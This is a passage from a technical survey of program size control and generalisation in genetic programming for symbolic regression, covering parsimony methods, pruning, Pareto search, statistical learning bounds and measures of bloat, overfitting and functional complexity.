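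Suppose there are 12 bins and 500 programs, and fitness is again 1 minus the error. Bins with average fitnesses of 0.900 and 0.905 get almost the same capacity, so if all the bins are this close, each holds about 42 programs. A and B compete for places only with programs of their own size. They compete with each other later, when ordinary selection picks parents, and B then wins. The bin for one to five nodes holds only about 8% of the population, so equalisation blocks the surplus of tiny programs that crossover produces, as well as very large programs.

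The method can waste a lot of computation by evaluating many children and then rejecting them. Kronberger describes a faster version that discards a child without evaluating it if its bin is full, but this can discard the best program of the run.

### Searching on error and size together

Two-objective search compares programs on error and size separately, without converting nodes into error. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Program A is smaller but less accurate than program B, so neither dominates the other. The programs that no other program dominates form the Pareto front, and A and B can both stay on it.

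A third program can change this. Suppose program C has an error of 0.094 and 50 nodes. C dominates B, which drops to the second front, but A stays on the first because it is still the smallest. A selection rule that ranks programs by front now places A above B, although neither has changed.

The smallest program is always on the front, however large its error. Kubalík warns that without a countermeasure, the population can cluster at the two ends of the front, with large, accurate programs at one end and tiny, useless ones at the other. Methods such as NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for several objectives, therefore favour programs in sparsely populated parts of the front. Another remedy is to compare programs by error alone with probability F and by front otherwise. With C present and F at 0.8, B beats A 80% of the time. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018)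 describes a simpler algorithm, Neumann's SMO-GP, in which the number of programs in the population can vary during the run.

A two-objective run produces a set of programs, so someone still has to choose between A and B. Kronberger describes systems that keep an archive of the programs on the Pareto front for validation error and size. The user can then see how much each extra node improves accuracy on data that wasn't used to calculate fitness.

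### Simplification and pruning

Simplification rewrites a program instead of choosing between programs. An algebraic simplifier replaces both x − x and 0·(x·x + 3) with 0. The predictions stay the same, except in cases such as replacing x/x with 1, which are equal only when x is not zero. Kronberger points out that no list of rules can cover all the useless code that evolution produces.

Pruning instead measures the effect of each subtree by replacing it with a constant, running the shortened program and checking how much the error rises. Kronberger's version draws a few subtrees at random and removes the one whose removal raises the error least relative to the reduction in size. It repeats this until the error has risen by a set amount or the program has shrunk enough. To save time, it tests each change on a random sample of the training cases.

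Suppose B consists of A, a plus sign and a subtree of 39 nodes. Replacing that subtree with zero raises the error by 0.005, and removing another subtree of three nodes from B raises it by 0.002. Kronberger's rule divides the rise in error by the ratio of the old size to the new one, which is 60/21 for the large subtree and 60/57 for the small one. The scores are about 0.0018 and 0.0019, so pruning tries the large subtree first. If the user tolerates a rise of 0.006, pruning reduces B to A with two spare nodes, but if the user tolerates only 0.001, both subtrees stay.

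This method misses code that cancels out because it removes only one subtree at a time. In x + 100·z − 100·z, deleting either product alone ruins the predictions, but deleting both leaves them unchanged. Aldeia's system instead stores subtrees in a table and uses locality-sensitive hashing to give those with similar predictions the same key. It can then replace a subtree with a simpler one that has the same key, even if no algebraic rule connects them.

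Both methods judge equivalence on the available data, so pruning on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 would shorten x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) to x, because the product is zero at those inputs. This lowers the test error if the true relationship is y = x, but greatly raises it if the longer formula is correct.

### Inactive and live code

Most size controls count nodes without checking what they do. The controls still differ in their effect on inactive and live code.

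| Control | Inactive code | Live code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Allowed up to the limit | Allowed up to the limit |
| Dynamic limit | Cannot raise the limit by itself | Can raise the limit if it produces a new best program |
| Linear penalty | Always a disadvantage | Stays if it lowers error by more than c per node |
| Covariant pressure | A disadvantage when c is positive | Stays if its gain per node is above the population's trend |
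| Lexicographic rule | Loses exact ties | Safe unless a shorter program has the same error |
| Bucketing | Loses ties within a bucket | Also loses when its gain is too small to change the bucket |
| Double tournament | A disadvantage in the size round | The same disadvantage in the size round |
| Tarpeian method | At risk in programs of above-average size | At the same risk |
| Operator equalisation | Limited by the bin for the program's size | Limited in the same way, with exceptions for new best programs |
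| Two objectives | Dominated by the same program without it | Stays if it lowers error at all |
| Algebraic simplification | Removed where a rule applies | Shortened without changing the predictions |
| Pruning | Removed when the test finds it | Removed if the error rises by less than the tolerance |

A control can directly change test error only by removing live code or code that would become active on new inputs. The lexicographic rule and two-objective search let live code stay if it lowers training error by any amount, even by fitting noise. Stricter controls remove some of that code, but they use the same training errors, so they cannot distinguish noise from a weak true effect.

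### How size control can cost accuracy

If B's extra nodes capture a true effect, every rule that prefers A causes underfitting. A heavy penalty can make the underfitting much worse. With a penalty of 0.01 per node, A scores 0.300 and B scores 0.695, while a one-node program with an error of 0.250 scores 0.260 and beats both. The search then concentrates on programs that are too simple to be useful.

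Even the lexicographic rule can block progress, although it never accepts a higher error to save nodes. Suppose an improvement needs two additions, neither of which lowers the error alone. After the first, the program is longer but no more accurate, so it loses ties to shorter programs and may disappear before the second addition occurs. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* examines the harm the rule can do on artificial test problems and proposes, as a remedy, a crossover that joins two programs.

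 That 2018 paper analyses very simple algorithms mathematically, so it bears on whether such harm is possible, not on how common it is.

Size control can also reduce diversity, the variety of programs in the population, because there are few different small programs. With three functions and two leaves, only 158 programs can be built with five nodes or fewer. If a control pushes a population of 1,000 down to that size, at least 842 are duplicates. Crossover then has little new material to combine, and the population may settle on a mediocre solution, which researchers call premature convergence.

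Kronberger observed this danger with pruning. Evolution seemed to depend on some inefficient code, and heavy pruning risked premature convergence by suddenly reducing diversity. Such code may provide material for later programs and protect working parts from crossover. Kronberger recommends monitoring diversity and countering any loss, for example with more mutation. Simplifying only the final program avoids the problem but does not shorten the run.

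### Tuning the penalty on validation data

*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* interprets parsimony pressure as a way to reduce structural complexity by shifting the search towards smaller trees. The user chooses how far to shift it by comparing several values of c on validation data. Because GP runs vary by chance, the user runs the search several times with each value and averages the validation errors of the resulting programs. The user then keeps the value with the lowest average and measures the final program's error once on separate test data.

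Suppose A has a validation error of 0.104. If B's is 0.101, its extra nodes have probably captured a real pattern, which favours a size penalty below 0.000125. If B's is 0.130, they have probably fitted noise, which favours a higher penalty.

In *SymbolLM-FE*, for example, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) evolve formulas from tabular data, then use a language model to refine them into new input variables for another predictor. During evolution, they add a penalty for each node to the mean squared error. They tried penalties of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 on a validation subset, chose the one that gave the lowest root mean squared error, and used it in all later experiments.

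This search did not include a penalty weight of zero, so it could not show whether the penalty helped at all. The range of weights may also suit some targets better than others. For A and B, even the lowest weight is 40 times the break-even value. The later experiments included both a share price and the control settings of an aircraft. Unless these targets are on similar scales, the same weight penalizes size much more strongly for one than for the other.

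Validation data can also switch a penalty on and off within a run. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) uses the correlation between training and validation fitness across programs to check for overfitting. When the correlation indicates overfitting, covariant parsimony pressure reduces the average program size. Otherwise, programs may grow. The validation data therefore influence the search in every generation.

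## What has been proved about program size and generalisation

A size limit reduces the number of programs that a search could return. Statistical learning theory uses that reduction to derive a guarantee about error on unseen cases, provided they come from the same source as the training cases. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the training range.

### The cost of choosing among many programs

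Suppose someone writes a program for a yes-or-no classification before seeing any data. Its error rate on 1,000 training cases is then a fair estimate of its error rate on new cases. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 3.9 percentage points higher. GP, however, chooses a program because it did well on the training cases, and when there are many candidates, some do well by luck. A guarantee for whichever program the search returns has to cover all the candidates at once, which widens the margin to

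√((ln N + ln 20) / (2n))

Here N is the number of candidate programs, n is the number of training cases, and ln 20 comes from the 95% confidence level.

For the 653,184 eleven-node programs counted earlier, the margin at 1,000 cases is 9.1 points if a positive output means "yes". The same functions and leaves can form about two trillion programs of 21 nodes, three million times as many, but the margin rises only to 12.5 points because it depends on the logarithm of N, the number of programs. Each extra node adds roughly the same amount to that logarithm. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives the classical form of this result, in which the number of cases needed grows in proportion to L·log|Σ| for programs of L symbols from an alphabet Σ.

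### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting programs does not work when they contain constants that can take any real value, because N is then infinite. Theorists instead measure how flexible a class of programs is. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x > a" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no". Rules of the form "yes if x is between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two points in every way, but they cannot label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no".

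For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples, true error exceeds training error by at most an amount of order √(d·log n / n). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that this bound is uninformative for very flexible classes.

Such a class can consist of very small programs. The rule "yes if sin(a·x) > 0" needs only a four-node formula with one adjustable constant, but its VC dimension is infinite. With a suitable a, the curve oscillates fast enough to produce any labels on certain sets of points, however large the sets. So whether small programs have low flexibility depends on which functions the user allows.

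Rademacher complexity also works for numerical predictions. It assigns +1 or −1 to each training input by coin flip, finds the program in the class whose outputs agree best with those labels, and averages the agreement over all possible flips:

average over σ of max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ, and f ranges over the programs in the class. Because the labels are random, the score measures how well the class can fit noise. Suppose there are three inputs and every output is +1 or −1. A class with one program scores 0, since its agreements and disagreements with the labels cancel on average. A class containing the two constants +1 and −1 scores 0.5, the class of rules "+1 if x > a, otherwise −1" scores 0.67, and a class that can produce all eight labellings scores 1.

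### Program size as the data increase

In *A Statistical Learning Perspective of Genetic Programming*, Amil, Bredeche and colleagues (2009) used the VC dimension to prove theorems about bloat in classification. Gelly, Teytaud and colleagues (2005) gave a first version of these theorems in *A statistical learning theory approach of bloat*. Both papers concern how the size of the best-fitting program changes as the number of training cases rises, whereas the theories of bloat discussed earlier concern growth from one generation to the next on the same data.

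Amil and colleagues study programs that are lists of instructions with arithmetic, exponentials, comparisons and jumps. They prove that the VC dimension, d, is finite if the user limits running time and the numbers of constants and exponentials. Without exponentials, d is at most 4(m + 1)(t + 2), where m is the number of constants and t is a bound on running time. For four constants and a t of 50, this limit is 1,040. With that value of d and n = 10,000 training cases, √(d·ln n / n) is 0.98, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, since no error rate exceeds 1. They note that specific systems allow much better constants in the bound.

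They distinguish structural bloat from functional bloat. Structural bloat occurs when no program of limited length can come arbitrarily close to the best solution. The runs by Bomarito and colleagues are an example, because formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication must get longer to approximate 2 sin(x) + 3 more closely. This growth improves the fit, so it is not bloat in the usual sense. Functional bloat occurs when programs keep growing although a short optimal program exists. If the target is 14x², a search might return 14x² + 0·x³ + 0·x⁴, or polynomials with more and more extra terms whose coefficients shrink towards zero.

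### A perfect fit that is always wrong

When labels are noisy, even the best possible classifier makes some errors. A learning method is universally consistent if its error on new cases converges to that classifier's error as the training data increase, whatever the source of the data. Minimising training error alone does not guarantee this.

Amil and colleagues use a simple example to prove that a program can make no training errors and still fail on unseen data. The inputs are random real numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always 1. One program stores all the training inputs, returns 1 if its input is among them, and returns 0 otherwise. It makes no training errors, but it is wrong on a new input with probability 1, because the chance that a new random real number matches a stored one is zero.

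The one-node program 1 is always right, but it has the same training error as the memorising program, so training error cannot distinguish the two. Size distinguishes them because the memorising program needs a stored constant for every training case, and any fixed size limit excludes it once there are enough cases. The example proves that a perfect fit to the training data does not by itself guarantee good performance on unseen data. It does not show that GP tends to find programs that memorise.

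### Limits and penalties

A user can relax the size limit as the number of training cases, n, grows. If the VC dimension that the limit allows rises without bound, but more slowly than n/ln n, the best-fitting program's error on new cases converges to the lowest error that the available programs can approach. However, the program's complexity can also rise without bound, even if one of the simplest programs is optimal.

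Noise causes this growth. If the labels in one region of the inputs are coin flips, no program can be right more than half the time there on new cases, but larger programs can match more of the flips in the training data. The best-fitting program therefore keeps growing as the size limit rises. In this setting, its test error still approaches the lowest attainable level, because the number of training cases grows faster than the flexibility of the programs.

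A permanent limit on complexity would stop the growth, but in cases of structural bloat it would also prevent the method from reaching the lowest attainable error. Amil and colleagues prove that if the best error at every fixed level of complexity is higher than this, a method can converge to the lowest error only by using ever more complex programs.

Penalties offer another route to universal consistency. The method in the theorem, called structural risk minimisation, chooses the program with the lowest value of

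training error + √(32·V·ln(e·n) / n)

where V is an upper bound on the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the program. At 1,000 cases, the penalty is 1.59 for a V of 10 and 2.25 for a V of 20. A program in the larger class would have to lower the training error rate by 66 percentage points to win. The guarantee of convergence is for unlimited data, and at ordinary sample sizes this penalty would usually cause severe underfitting.

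Amil and colleagues combine a limit on VC dimension with a penalty on program size to get the best attainable error without needless growth. The limit must rise more slowly than ln n, where n is the number of cases. This is very restrictive, since at a million cases √(ln n), which rises slowly enough, allows a VC dimension of less than 4, whereas √n would allow 1,000. The weight of the penalty must fall towards zero as the data increase, because a constant penalty per node would permanently exclude real effects that reduce error by less than the penalty. But the weight must fall more slowly than the gains available from fitting noise, which shrink roughly as 1/√n. A weight proportional to n^(−0.4) would be suitable, because it falls about 6.3-fold between 100 and 10,000 cases, while those gains shrink about tenfold.

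If a finite optimal program exists, the complexity of the chosen program converges to that of the optimal one. This suggests lowering the parsimony coefficient as the dataset grows, though the theorem does not determine its value for any particular dataset.

### Why validation data do not prevent growth

Users can also choose the level of complexity with validation data. Suppose GP returns the best-fitting program at each of ten size levels, and the user keeps the one with the lowest validation error. If all the labels are coin flips, every program has a true error rate of 50%, so the choice depends on luck. Amil and colleagues prove that when each level has its own training and validation data, there are data sources for which all ten levels become equally likely to be chosen. The simplest level is then chosen only one time in ten, even though it contains an optimal program.

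Users more often use the same training and validation data for every level of complexity, or use cross-validation. Amil and colleagues prove that, for any level of complexity, there is a data source for which one of the simplest programs is optimal, yet these methods repeatedly choose programs above that level as the amount of data grows.

These theorems concern the size of the chosen program, not its accuracy. Validation data can show that a larger program predicts worse, but in the coin-flip example the larger program is no less accurate. The result matters to someone who wants a short formula, but someone who wants only low test error has little reason to stop using validation data because of it.

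### The classification experiment

Amil and colleagues also ran GP on a problem with one input, x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label was positive with probability 0.25 when x was below 0.4, 0.5 when x was between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.75 when x was above 0.6. The lowest possible error rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Labels in the middle range are equally likely to be positive or negative, and this kind of noise makes the best-fitting program grow.

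The experiments compared five settings: no size limit, a depth limit of 17 levels, and the same depth limit with three strengths of size penalty. For a program of t nodes and n training cases, the penalty was k·√(t²·log₂(t) / n), with k at 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. With 100 training cases, a 100-node program had a penalty of about 0.003, 0.03 or 0.26. All five settings used lexicographic tie-breaking. The number of training cases ranged from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. Each combination of setting and number of training cases had 100 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations.

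Breaking ties by size did not stop programs from growing large, either without a limit or with the depth limit alone. The penalised runs appeared to have lower error on new inputs. Average error converged towards 0.3 as the number of cases rose with k at either 0.001 or 0.01, and at 0.01 the programs also stayed small.

The problem favours small programs, though. If the sign of the output gives the class, the five-node program x + x − 1 already reaches the best possible error. A heavy penalty on size is therefore unlikely to cause underfitting here, but it easily could if the true relationship needed fifty nodes. The experiment also had no noise-free version, so the large trees do not show that fitting noise caused the growth. Amil and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the effect of noise but not how a search behaves with limited computing power.

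### A bound for symbolic regression

In April 2026, Masahiro Nomura, Ryoki Hamano and Isao Ono derived a bound for formulas with adjustable constants in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every formula within the chosen limits satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + C₁·R·G·√(s/n) + C₂·B·√(ln|T| / n) + C₃·√(ln(1/δ) / n)

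Here s is the limit on nodes, n is the number of training cases, and |T| is the number of tree structures within the size and depth limits. R is the limit on the magnitude of the constants, B is the largest prediction allowed, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. G is the most a prediction can change per unit of change in the constants. Error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

The term with G accounts for fitting constants. For a single tree structure, it depends on the number of constants rather than the number of nodes, and the bound uses s because a tree cannot have more constants than nodes. How sensitive predictions are to the constants can matter far more than tree size. At x = 2, with c near 1, the prediction of the five-node formula exp(exp(c·x)) changes at a rate of about 24,000 per unit of c. At the same input, the rate for the eight-node formula sin(c₁·x) + c₂·x is at most about 2.8,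 whatever the values of its constants.

Nomura and colleagues use this term to explain why numerically stable operators may help on unseen data. They also discuss interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of possible outputs from the ranges of the inputs. A system can use it to reject formulas that could divide by zero or produce enormous values. The theorem applies only if every allowed formula's predictions stay between −B and B for every possible input. Unrestricted division violates that condition.

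The term with |T| is the cost of selecting a structure. If every operator takes one or two arguments, then for large trees the main part of ln|T| is at most

s · ln(ρ · number of operators · number of leaf symbols), with ρ = 4cos²(π/(D + 2))

D is the depth limit, counted in links from the root to the deepest leaf. The factor ρ is 3.25 at depth 5 and 3.89 at depth 17, and it approaches 4 as the depth limit rises. With four operators and four leaf symbols, one of which stands for an adjustable constant, the values are:

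| Node limit | Depth limit | Main part of ln\|T\| | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 207 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 5 | 198 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 17 | 103 | 10.2 |

Halving the node limit lowers both the structure term and the constant-fitting term by 29%. Reducing the depth limit from 17 to 5 lowers the structure term by only about 2%.

However, a depth limit also caps size, so it has a much larger effect when the node limit is loose. A tree of depth 5 whose operators take two arguments has at most 63 nodes. With a node limit of 250, reducing the depth limit from 17 to 5 roughly halves the structure term for such trees.

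The formula overestimates the number of trees because it multiplies by both the number of operators and the number of leaf symbols at every node, although each node holds only an operator or a leaf symbol. If all four operators take two arguments, the exact logarithm for trees of up to 50 nodes is about 96, not 207. Even this smaller value gives a weak guarantee. In the proof, the choice of structure adds B·√(2·ln|T| / n) to the Rademacher complexity. With ln|T| = 96, 100 cases and B = 1, this term is about 1.4, while the error cannot exceed 1. Nomura and colleagues call their bound conservative because it relies on worst cases.

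### What the bounds count

A formula can have low test error even when the upper bound on that error is high. Every formula within the limits gets the same margin, so under a 50-node limit the one-node formula x gets no better guarantee than a 50-node formula. Nomura and colleagues interpret bloat as an expansion of the class of formulas the search considers. But if the limit stays at 50 nodes, |T| stays the same even when the average formula in the population grows from 10 nodes to 40.

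A different bound, described in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), can give shorter programs a smaller margin. The user gives each program a weight before seeing the data, with a total of at most 1, and programs with more weight get a smaller margin. In the classification formula above, ln(1/weight) replaces ln N. The user can give short programs the most weight, but the proof also holds for any other weights that meet these conditions. If the user gives half the total weight to one program of 1,000 nodes, its margin at 1,000 cases is only 4.3 points.

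*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly proves that adding the same function to every member of a class leaves the class's Rademacher complexity unchanged. For example, adding one fixed 1,000-node formula to every program of up to eleven nodes would make the programs about a hundred times as large, but the class would be no better at fitting noise. Short programs have an advantage in these theorems only because there are few of them, and the theorems do not show that a short formula is more likely to be true.

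Counting trees also penalises harmless code. |T| counts x and x + (x − x)(x·x + 3) as two structures, although they compute the same function. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) measured this duplication in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*. They generated all formulas in one variable with up to ten nodes, built from six operators, and used algebraic rules to merge equivalent ones. This left 80,407 distinct expressions, about one for every 50 trees. The number of trees per distinct expression grew exponentially with the size limit.

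Counting distinct expressions instead of trees reduces the logarithm from about 15.2 to 11.3 and its square root by about 14%, so the effect on the bound is smaller than the factor of 50 suggests. A bound based on distinct functions would not penalise code that is inactive on every possible input, but it would still penalise code that is inactive only on the training inputs.

### What GP finds within a limit

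The bounds of Nomura and colleagues hold however the search chooses its formula, so they apply to any form of crossover or selection but do not predict which formula GP will return. In the runs by Kronberger and colleagues with a ten-node limit, GP evaluated up to 25,000 expressions, of which only 10% to 20% were distinct. These distinct expressions made up about 3% to 6% of the 80,407 available.

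The guarantee would fail if N were replaced with the few thousand expressions that GP visited, because GP uses the training data to decide where to search. Different training data would have led it to other expressions, and the margin has to cover those as well. Nomura and colleagues leave to future work the problem of describing the structures that a search effectively explores.

The theorems of Amil and colleagues are limited in a different way, because they describe programs that exactly minimise training error or penalised error. Kronberger and colleagues found that GP did not find such programs even in small search spaces. They ran GP on measurements of flow in rough pipes and of acceleration in galaxies, 50 times for each dataset and size limit. No run found the best formula when the limit was ten or twelve nodes. On the pipe data with a twelve-node limit, the average MSE was 0.0054,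 compared with 0.0015 for the best possible formula.

With a limit of 20 nodes, the average MSE fell to 0.0013. GP also often found formulas that simplified to twelve nodes or fewer and had an MSE below 0.002, which it had never reached under the twelve-node limit. A size limit therefore affects which of the allowed formulas GP can reach, and here a looser one helped it find better short formulas. One possible reason is that code with no present effect may become useful later, as *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (de França, 2025) suggests. The MSEs are training errors, so they do not show whether the formulas would predict new data better.

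### Proofs that include the search

A few proofs follow a search step by step, but for highly simplified systems. According to *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, most concern a single program that changes by mutation, with no population or crossover. In many of the problems, fitness is calculated from the tree's structure, without running the program. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) describes the assumptions in existing theory as too strong and far from practice.

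*Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) proves a result about unseen inputs. The target function is true only when all v input variables are true, and the search can use AND and OR. At each step, the system inserts, deletes or replaces part of one program and draws a fresh random sample of inputs. It keeps the change if the new program makes no more errors than the old one on that sample and stays within a limit on leaves. It stops when the number of errors on the sample is low enough.

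For v variables and any constant c > 0, a sample of v^c·(log₂ v)² inputs is enough for an error rate of at most v^(−c) on all possible inputs. The probability of success approaches 1 as v grows, and the number of steps grows only as log v. With 50 variables and c = 1, the formula gives a sample of about 1,600 inputs and an error rate of at most 2%.

This guarantee applies to a program that an evolutionary search finds, but the setting avoids the usual cause of overfitting. Each comparison uses new inputs, so the search cannot gradually fit the noise in one fixed training set. In simulations with 50 variables, continuing the search until the sampled error reached zero gave better programs than stopping earlier. The target is also easy to approximate, because it is true for only one of the 2^v possible inputs. A program that checks only six of the 50 variables is wrong on about 1.6% of inputs.

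Doerr and colleagues also prove that a size limit can trap the search. Suppose the program has reached its limit and consists of many copies of "x₁ AND x₂" joined by OR. If mutation can delete or replace only one leaf at a time, every such change makes the program worse and any insertion would exceed the limit, so the search can never reach the target. In 500 runs per setting, this happened in at most 1.6% of runs under the tightest limits and never when the limit was twice the number of variables. Allowing the system to delete whole subtrees removed the trap.

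Even without the trap, a tight limit slowed the search. With 16 variables, subtree deletion and a fitness test on every possible input, runs took an average of 545 steps with a limit of 16 leaves and 221 steps without a limit. The final programs in the unlimited runs had about 25 leaves. The extra leaves did not reduce accuracy, because every run produced a program that was correct on all inputs.

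## Measurements of program size against test error

The proofs limit how far test error can exceed training error, but ordinary searches may never come near those limits. Researchers therefore record program size and test error in actual runs and check whether the two are correlated. This requires measures of bloat and overfitting. Vanneschi and colleagues proposed both in 2010, along with a measure of functional complexity, because many researchers expected overfitting to depend on how a program behaves.

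### Scores for bloat and overfitting

Their bloat score compares the growth of the population with its improvement:

bloat(g) = [(S(g) − S(0)) / S(0)] / [(E(0) − E(g)) / E(0)]

S(g) is the average program size in generation g, and E(g) is the average training error. The formula assumes that the random programs of generation 0 contain no bloat. Turner and Miller used the same ratio for Cartesian GP, with the number of active nodes in place of program size.

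The overfitting score follows the best program of each generation, judged by training error. It is zero if that program's test error is lower than its training error, or lower than any earlier best program's test error. Otherwise it is

overfitting(g) = |test(g) − train(g)| − |test(b) − train(b)|

where b is the generation with the lowest test error so far. An invented run gives these values:

| Generation | Average size | Average training error | Bloat | Best program: training error | Best program: test error | Overfitting |
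|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 140 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

At generation 100, the average program has grown by 600%, to seven times its original size, while the average error has fallen by 62%. The ratio of growth to error reduction is 9.7. The overfitting score stays at zero until generation 50 because test error is still falling, even though the gap between test and training error widens from 0.2 to 1.0.

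Neither score is easy to interpret on its own. The denominator of the bloat ratio can never exceed 1, because error can't fall below zero. If a population starts at 20 nodes and grows to the 140 needed to express the true relationship, it will therefore score at least 6, even though every added node was necessary. A score that keeps rising while error stays the same is better evidence of bloat than a high score. Averages are also sensitive to outliers. In a population of 500, a single program with an error of 5,000 adds 10 to the average error.

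Dabhi and Chaudhary mention another measure of bloat, the complexity of the evolved formula minus that of the target formula. It works only when the researcher already knows the target formula. They also object that the overfitting score depends on how the researcher splits the data. Suppose the test cases happen to be easier than the training cases, and test error rises from 1.2 to 1.9 while training error stays at 2.0. The score stays at zero even though the program is getting worse on unseen data.

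### Slopes as a measure of complexity

The third measure is a cheap substitute for curvature. Exact curvature requires first and second derivatives in every input variable, which would be expensive for a whole population and impossible for programs that are not differentiable. The slope-based measure needs only the program's outputs on the training cases. For one input variable, it sorts the cases by that variable, calculates the slope between each pair of neighbours, and adds up the changes in slope:

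complexity = |s₁ − s₂| + |s₂ − s₃| + |s₃ − s₄| + …

A straight line scores zero. A gentle curve scores a little, and a zigzag scores the most, because changing from a positive slope to a negative one makes the difference in slope large. With several input variables, the calculation runs once for each variable and combines the results.

This complexity measure depends only on a program's outputs at the training inputs, so it can give the same score to programs that behave very differently elsewhere. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the program x from the first section has slopes of 1 and 1, so its complexity is 0. The overfitted quadratic 0.1 + x(0.6 + 0.2x) has outputs of 0.1, 0.9 and 2.1, slopes of 0.8 and 1.2, and a complexity of 0.4. The cosine program x + 0.1·cos(πx) has the same outputs at those inputs, so it also scores 0.4, although its error at x = 4 is 0.1 and the quadratic's is 1.7. Any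 two programs that fit the training data perfectly also get the same score, so x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) scores 0, as x does, despite an error of 24 at x = 4.

The problem is worse with several input variables. The program 0.1·x₁ + 10·x₂ is a flat plane. In four cases where x₁ is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and x₂ alternates between 0 and 1, its outputs sorted by x₁ are 0.1, 10.2, 0.3 and 10.4. The slopes between them are 10.1, −9.9 and 10.1, which gives a complexity of 40 even though the function has no curvature. The slopes alternate because x₂ changes from case to case, and sorting by x₁ ignores this.

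In the master's thesis *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (NOVA University Lisbon), Magessi (2024) changed the measure in two ways. The revised measure skips variables that the program does not use, and it averages the changes in slope, so a larger dataset does not automatically give a higher score. The plane above would still look complex because it uses both variables.

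### Other measures of functional complexity

Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog introduced the order of nonlinearity in 2009. It is roughly the lowest degree a polynomial needs to approximate a program's output to a chosen accuracy. On inputs from 0 to 2, with an allowed deviation of 0.01, the line x needs degree 1, the quadratic degree 2 and the cosine program degree 4. The measure therefore separates the quadratic from the cosine program, but it gives the cosine program the higher score even though that program predicts better at 3 and 4. Magessi adds that the measure can overestimate complexity and is hard to extend to many variables.

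Hölder regularity describes how jagged a function is at a point. It uses the largest exponent α for which the output changes by at most a constant times hᵅ within a small distance h of the point, so a lower exponent means the function is more jagged there. At zero, |x| has an exponent of 1 and √|x| has an exponent of 0.5, because √|x| changes much more abruptly.

An even simpler measure is the variance of a program's outputs, which Azad and Ryan minimise along with training error in *Variance based Selection to Improve Test Set Performance in Genetic Programming*. They point out that variance can be calculated without target values, and so on any inputs, including ones outside the training data. But variance doesn't account for where the outputs change. Over inputs spread evenly from 0 to 100, the straight line x has a variance of about 833, while 0.1·sin(1000x), which oscillates rapidly,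 has a variance of about 0.005.

Other measures compare distances between inputs with distances between outputs. The graph-based measure of Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming*, identifies training inputs that are close together but have very different outputs. The user has to decide what counts as close. Vanneschi and Castelli (2021), in *Soft target and functional complexity reduction*, remove that choice by correlating the distances between all pairs of inputs with the distances between the corresponding outputs. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is 1 for the program x. It is −1 for x·x, because its outputs differ by 1 for neighbouring inputs but are the same for −1 and 1, the most distant pair.

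Haut, Huang and Alessio (2025), in *Data-Informed Model Complexity Metric for Optimizing Symbolic Regression Models*, proposed a measure for choosing among programs after the search. They compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at about three points and average its rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the output curves. A plane has rank 0, (x + y)² has rank 1 and x² + y² has rank 2. They prefer programs whose rank matches the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, meaning the number of variables needed to describe them. For example, readings from ten thermometers in the same room have an intrinsic dimension of about 1. Rank does not measure how sharply the output bends, so sin(1000x) and x² both usually get a 1. Sambo (2022) instead treats a program's running time as a sign of its complexity.

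### Does functional complexity follow overfitting?

Vanneschi and colleagues tried their three measures on a simple two-dimensional test function and on two real regression problems with more dimensions. They considered the results encouraging and the measures suitable for these problems, but left the relationship between bloat, overfitting and complexity mostly to future work.

*An Empirical Study of Functional Complexity as an Indicator of Overfitting* (Trujillo, Silva and colleagues, 2011) compared the slope-based measure with one based on Hölder regularity on symbolic regression problems. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, though the regularity measure might identify extreme cases. The negative result is more credible because Silva and Vanneschi, who helped create the slope-based measure, were among the researchers who reported its weakness. The false zigzags described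 above may partly explain why the slope-based measure did badly, but they would not explain why the regularity measure did too.

Magessi's thesis reported a more favourable result, a correlation between slope-based complexity and overfitting on eight regression datasets. Magessi also used the measure in selection, in two versions. The first used double tournaments, with complexity in place of program size. The second used a rule from Azad and Ryan that first checks whether one program dominates the other. If neither does, a program wins when its error plus its complexity is less than the square root of the sum of the squares of the other's error and complexity. For example, a program with an error of 3 and a complexity of 1 beats one with an error of 1 and a complexity of 6, because 4 is less than √37, or about 6.1. If neither program passes this test, the simpler one wins. Both versions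 reduced overfitting compared with standard GP.

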